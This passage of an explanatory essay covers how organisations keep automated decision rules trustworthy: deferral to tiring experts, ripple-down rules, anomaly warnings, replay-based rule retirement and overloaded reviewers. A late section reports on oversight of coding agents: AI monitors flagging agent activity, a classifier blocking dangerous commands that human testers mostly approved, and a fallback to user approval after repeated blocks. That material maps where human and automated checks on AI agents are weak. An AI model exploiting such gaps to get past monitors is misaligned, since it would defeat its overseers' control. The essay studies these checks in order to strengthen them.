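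The formula depends on accurate error rates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. A stale rule is a bad case of this, because until somebody audits the costumes, the shop will believe that the rule is wrong on 1% of them and will see no reason to hand any back.

The fallback's error rate can change too, even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues keep the usual formula but use the expert's accuracy at the time of the decision. They trained a neural network to send chest X-rays to a simulated radiologist when the radiologist was fresh and to handle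 more of them itself as the radiologist tired. The combined score rose from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the expert's usual pattern. In a test with image labels, withholding all feedback on whether the expert had been right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. A shop whose clerks tire in the afternoon could get much of the gain from a fixed timetable for when to send them cases. Feedback matters more when the pattern changes. But according to Mou and colleagues, a system can't detect that an expert has recovered if it rarely sends them cases, so they suggest sending a few anyway.

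### Corrections as local exceptions

Once the shop knows that late costume returns are never allowed, it can add an exception to its rules instead of having a clerk repeat the decision 150 times a day. But the exception could cause errors in other cases. *Ripple-down rules*, a method from around 1990, limits that risk by keeping each correction local. *Ripple Down Rules*, a UNSW reading list, summarizes Compton and Jansen's original argument that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion but can justify one in a particular context. It is therefore better to ask them to correct one wrong answer than to write a complete set of rules.

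Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, describe a system that stores a *cornerstone case* with every rule, the case that led somebody to add that rule. When a rule gives a wrong answer for a new case, the system lists the differences between that case and the rule's cornerstone case. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the condition for an exception to the rule, and the new case becomes the exception's cornerstone case.

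Suppose the refund rule's cornerstone is a $25 scarf returned on day 20, and the rule has just approved a $25 costume, also returned on day 20. The only difference is the product. An engineer therefore can't fix the error by cutting the window to 14 days for everything, because that condition would fit the scarf as well. The engineer has to mention costumes. After one more correction, the rule might read:

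> If the amount is under $40 and the purchase was at most 30 days ago, approve,
>
> except if the product is a costume, reject,
>
> except if the purchase was at most 14 days ago, approve.

The last line was added because "costume" alone was too broad. Nobody noticed until the rule refused a costume returned on day 5, because the system had only the scarf case for comparison. In a later version of the method, the new rule is compared with all the stored cases, and the expert adds conditions until it no longer matches any of them by mistake. Compton and colleagues found that experts usually write a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of these cases. This check is still weaker than the one at SF Express, which covers every past case that the old rules got right.

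Pathologists used ripple-down rules to build PEIRS, a large system for interpreting laboratory reports. They did this without help from specialist engineers, while the system was already in routine use. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) applies the same method to software agents that must choose their next goal, such as digging out a buried person.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

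Ripple-down rules only help if somebody notices the wrong answer. In the 1990s the same researchers added warnings to their systems and called the method *prudence*. For each path through the rules, the system records every value that has appeared in each field, including fields that no rule uses. For numbers it records only the lowest and highest. If a new case has a value outside these records, the system gives its answer with a warning, and a person checks it. If the answer is right, the system adds the new value to its records, and if it is wrong, the person adds an exception.

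In the first study, reported in *Prudent Expert-Systems with Credentials* (Edwards et al., 1995), a human expert built the rules. Compton and colleagues then ran larger tests with a program in place of the expert.

| Task | Cases | Errors without a warning | False-warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reports, human expert | 1,610 | 0% | 47% |
| Thyroid tests | 21,822 | 8% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 19% | 7% |
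| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 28% | 14% |

In the thyroid test, only 47 of the 21,822 cases got a wrong answer without a warning. Nearly all of these had several slightly abnormal results, each within the range of earlier cases. The method checks one field at a time, so it misses unusual combinations. That also explains the poor results on board games, where the significance of a piece on one square depends on the rest of the board.

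The refund shop would run into the same problem. The first costume return would trigger a warning. If it arrived on day 5, a clerk would confirm the approval and "costume" would join the list. Day 20 is already on the list because of the scarves, so the first late costume return would then go through without a warning.

Error detection depends heavily on how the record is kept. When Compton and colleagues kept one list per conclusion instead of one per path, the thyroid system missed 52% of its errors, because values that were normal for one rule hid values that were strange for another. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* describes a method for systems in which a case can follow several paths at once. The method gives a warning when the combination of paths is unusual. Prayote (2007), in *Knowledge based anomaly detection*, reports using simple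 statistics for each group of cases to cut false warnings to about 5%.

At a false-warning rate of 15%, the refund rule would send 900 good requests a day back for checking. Checking them would cost $9 a day with the model or $900 with clerks. At a 5% rate, clerks would cost $300 a day. The model is the obvious choice for most warnings, but for a new product with its own return policy, the model may have no more relevant information than the rule. One advantage of Prudence over SHIFT-JEV's method of declining risky cases is that it needs no probabilities, so it works with a frozen rule.

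### Retiring rules by replay

Ceder and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology, built a system that adds and retires rules automatically. A simulated robot has to cross a warehouse. Its controller looks only four seconds ahead, so the robot gets stuck at large obstacles that aren't on its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor decides whether the robot should carry on, plan a new route, wait, turn, rejoin its route or call a human.

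At first a language model, GPT-6 Luna, makes these decisions from a report with about forty fields. The system turns the answers into a decision tree based on thirteen features, such as how long the robot has been standing still and what is blocking it:

1. A new rule starts out broad, typically using only the first three features.
2. The tree begins to use the rule once the teacher has given the same answer in two separate episodes.
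3. If the teacher contradicts the rule, the system splits it at the first feature on which the two situations differ.
4. After three contradictions on one path, the teacher decides all the situations there.

Once the tree uses a rule, the system stops consulting the teacher about the situations that rule covers, so the teacher's answers can no longer show that the rule is wrong. Some other check has to find the bad rules.

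That check is *counterfactual replay*. After each episode, the simulator runs it again with one of the supervisor's interventions replaced by "carry on", and labels the intervention by comparing the two runs:

| What happens without the intervention | Label |
|---|---|
| The robot fails, or arrives more than 10 steps later | Needed |
| It arrives at about the same time | Unnecessary |
| It arrives more than 10 steps sooner, or succeeds where it had failed | Harmful |
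| It fails in both runs | Unclear |

The system retires a rule once ten of its interventions have been labeled unnecessary or harmful and at most one has been labeled needed. (An appendix gives the limit as one label in ten.) This standard protects useful rules, because a needed intervention usually saves the whole episode, while a harmful one mostly wastes time. The teacher then resumes handling the situations the rule covered, and its prompt now mentions the retirement.

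#### The rule about waiting for pedestrians

The clearest example is a rule that made the robot wait whenever a moving pedestrian was ahead. The system also has a simpler test of success, whether the robot makes progress after an intervention. The waiting rule passed this test almost every time, because pedestrians walk on and the robot then gets moving. But the replays showed that the robot would have been fine without waiting. In all three runs, the system retired the rule at the sixth episode, after ten unnecessary or harmful waits and no needed ones.

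Versions of the system without replay kept the rule and waited about 500 times per run, compared with 148 for a set of handwritten rules. When the obstacle had broken down and would never move, the robot kept renewing its wait until it ran out of steps, when it should have called a human.

The next table shows how many layouts ended correctly, meaning the robot reached the goal or called a human when there was no way through. The trees were frozen and no language model was available for the held-out and unseen layouts.

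| Supervisor | 20 held-out layouts | 200 learning layouts | 100 unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| Handwritten rules | 18 | 197 | 95 |
| Language model at every check | 16.3 | – | – |
| Tree that only copies the teacher | 18 | 192 | 92 |
| Tree with the progress test but no replay | 18 | 194 | 92.7 |
| Tree with replay and retirement | 18.3 | 198 | 94.7 |

The figures for the trees and the language model are averages of three runs. Results on the held-out layouts don't distinguish the trees from each other or from the handwritten rules, since the 0.3 comes from one extra success in one run. The evidence for replay is in the other two columns, where the full method does about as well as the handwritten rules and the simpler trees do slightly worse. Removing replay also removed retirement, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

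The language model did worse than the tree it was used to train. Delay may partly explain this, because the model's answers took effect about a second and a half after the report, when the robot and the pedestrians had already moved. The model also needed about 25 calls per episode, while the frozen tree needed none.

A retired rule sometimes came back. When the robot drove the same layout six times in a row, the system retired its waiting rule in eight of nine runs on the three layouts where it did badly. But the teacher tended to give the same answer again, and in two runs the tree relearned the retired rule from it at the next visit. Handing cases back to the teacher works poorly when the teacher's judgment was the problem. Meta's system temporarily blocks a pattern that has failed its tests, and a similar block on retired rules would have helped here. A person should also review any rule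 that comes up for promotion again.

#### Replay without a simulator

Replay requires a simulator because it has to show what would have happened under a different decision, and the pedestrians' movements in a real warehouse can't be repeated. In the simulated warehouse, the same random seed produces the same pedestrians every time. Even there, the controller had a time limit for its calculations, so a busy laptop could change the robot's path. The researchers discarded labels when a rerun had diverged too early.

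The refund shop often doesn't need a simulator. One customer's refund rarely affects the next request, so a clerk can learn most of what a replay would show by judging an old request again.

That doesn't work when the rule's action affects the outcome. Suppose the shop requires a photograph for every refund over $30 to discourage false claims. Most of the customers who send one turn out to be honest, so the rule looks successful, just as waiting for pedestrians did. To test the rule, the shop could skip the photograph for a random 5% of these requests and see whether fraud is more common among them than among the rest.

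This is easier for software teams, who can restore an old copy of their files and run a task again. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for coding-agent rules and also recommends setting the computer's clock back to match the old files.

### Suspending and restoring a rule

Suppose the shop suspends the refund rule whenever a weekly audit of 300 decisions finds 12 or more errors, and restores it whenever an audit finds fewer. If the true error rate settles at 4%, the audits will find 12 errors on average. The rule will be suspended in 54% of weeks, essentially at random, and will switch on or off about every other week. Each switch changes how much work the fallback gets and how customers are treated, even though neither the rule nor the requests have changed.

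Separate thresholds for suspending and restoring the rule prevent this. The shop could suspend the rule at 12 errors and restore it only after two audits in a row with 8 or fewer. If the true error rate were still 4%, a pair of audits would have a 2% chance of meeting that standard, and the rule would stay suspended for about a year on average. If the error rate had returned to its normal 2%, the shop would restore the rule after about two and a half weeks.

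A suspended rule can run in shadow mode, which makes it easier to monitor than a live one. The fallback already judges every request, so the shop gets 6,000 comparisons a day without any extra judging. These comparisons only measure fidelity, so if the fallback is the shop's model, clerks still have to review a sample before the rule goes back into use.

Suspending a rule makes sense when the cause is temporary, such as the wave of returns after a sale. If the cause is permanent, the shop should change the rule or retire it. A changed rule counts as a new rule and has to go through all the tests for promotion again. Each suspension should also have an end date by which somebody must decide what to do with the rule. Otherwise, the shop may keep paying for the fallback after everyone has forgotten why the rule was suspended.

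### When the fallback can't cope

Suspending the refund rule adds 6,000 requests a day to the fallback. The model can handle them for another $60 a day in calls, while clerks, at two minutes per request, would need 200 hours a day, or 25 more people working eight-hour days. A plan that relies on people to take over needs to include where they will come from.

In large systems, people can review only a tiny fraction of cases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures of 60 billion posts a month on Facebook and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer.

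Platforms commonly send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed limits work badly because the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Harmful posts stay up while they wait in a growing queue on busy days, and reviewers sit idle on quiet days while the system makes mistakes they could have prevented. Their method sends a post to review only if this would prevent more loss than it would cause by delaying other posts. It estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting.

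The refund shop could similarly add 5 cents to the cost of using a clerk for each request in the queue. With 20 requests waiting, the cost rises from $1.75 to $2.75. With 200 waiting, it rises to $11.75, and only requests like the costumes, where the rule's expected cost is $12.50, are still worth handing over.

When there are several reviewers, the shop also has to decide who gets each case. If one clerk is better than the others at everything, the formula for a single case would send that clerk every request. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) instead assign a whole batch of cases at once, within each person's daily limit. In tests on fraud alerts, this lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though the nine fraud analysts were simulated. Alves and colleagues also warn against training a model to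 specialize in the cases it is meant to keep, because it will do badly on the rest if the reviewers are away. A narrow frozen rule will likewise do badly on cases it wasn't built for if an engineer widens it to clear a backlog.

Cases that nobody reviews produce no labels, yet an overloaded team will be tempted to cancel its audits first because no customer is waiting for them. To keep collecting useful labels, Lykouris and Weng have reviewers occasionally prioritize a post whose label would improve later decisions. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time so that these posts don't use up the reviewers' capacity.

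### When people approve what they are shown

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person examines it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test for carelessness, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command.

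Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught by just 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

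Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and developers at work may be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own at stake. Still, the difference is very large. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user. This looks odd given the results, because it moves decisions from the classifier to the user, who is worse at recognizing dangerous commands, perhaps late in a long session.

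People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements were shown the problems an AI judge had flagged. They accepted 75% of its findings about how the product looked, but only 46% were right by the standard of reviewers who hadn't seen the findings. Some of the difference may be real problems that people overlook unless somebody points them out, but probably not all of it is.

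Users of the coding agent rejected 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests asking people less often and about bigger questions. The refund shop could ask a manager once whether to accept late costume returns, instead of asking a clerk to confirm 150 separate refusals a day. For requests it still sends to clerks, the shop could hide the rule's answer and mix in a few old requests with known answers. If a clerk approves most of the known frauds, the shop should set the clerk's error rate in its cost formula much higher than 3%, and may find that the clerk's review isn't worth $1.

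### Decisions the rule has already made

Suspending a rule prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct past ones. If the shop recorded which version of the rule made each decision, it can list the cases that may need review. It should start with refusals, because those customers may still be owed money without knowing it. The stricter refund rule rejects 135 requests a day, or about 4,050 a month. The model can sort these for $40, and clerks can then read the ones it would have approved.

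Wrong approvals are harder to undo. Three weeks of late costume returns come to 3,150 refunds, or nearly $79,000. The shop could ask for the money back, but it told these customers their refunds were approved, and most of them had done nothing wrong. It would probably do better to accept the loss and pursue only clear fraud.

If the policy changes while a request is waiting, the clerk should still apply the policy that was in force when the customer bought the product, as with the October receipts.

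The shop should also mark the wrong decisions in its records. Otherwise the next search for patterns will find 3,150 approved refunds for late costumes and propose the same rule again.
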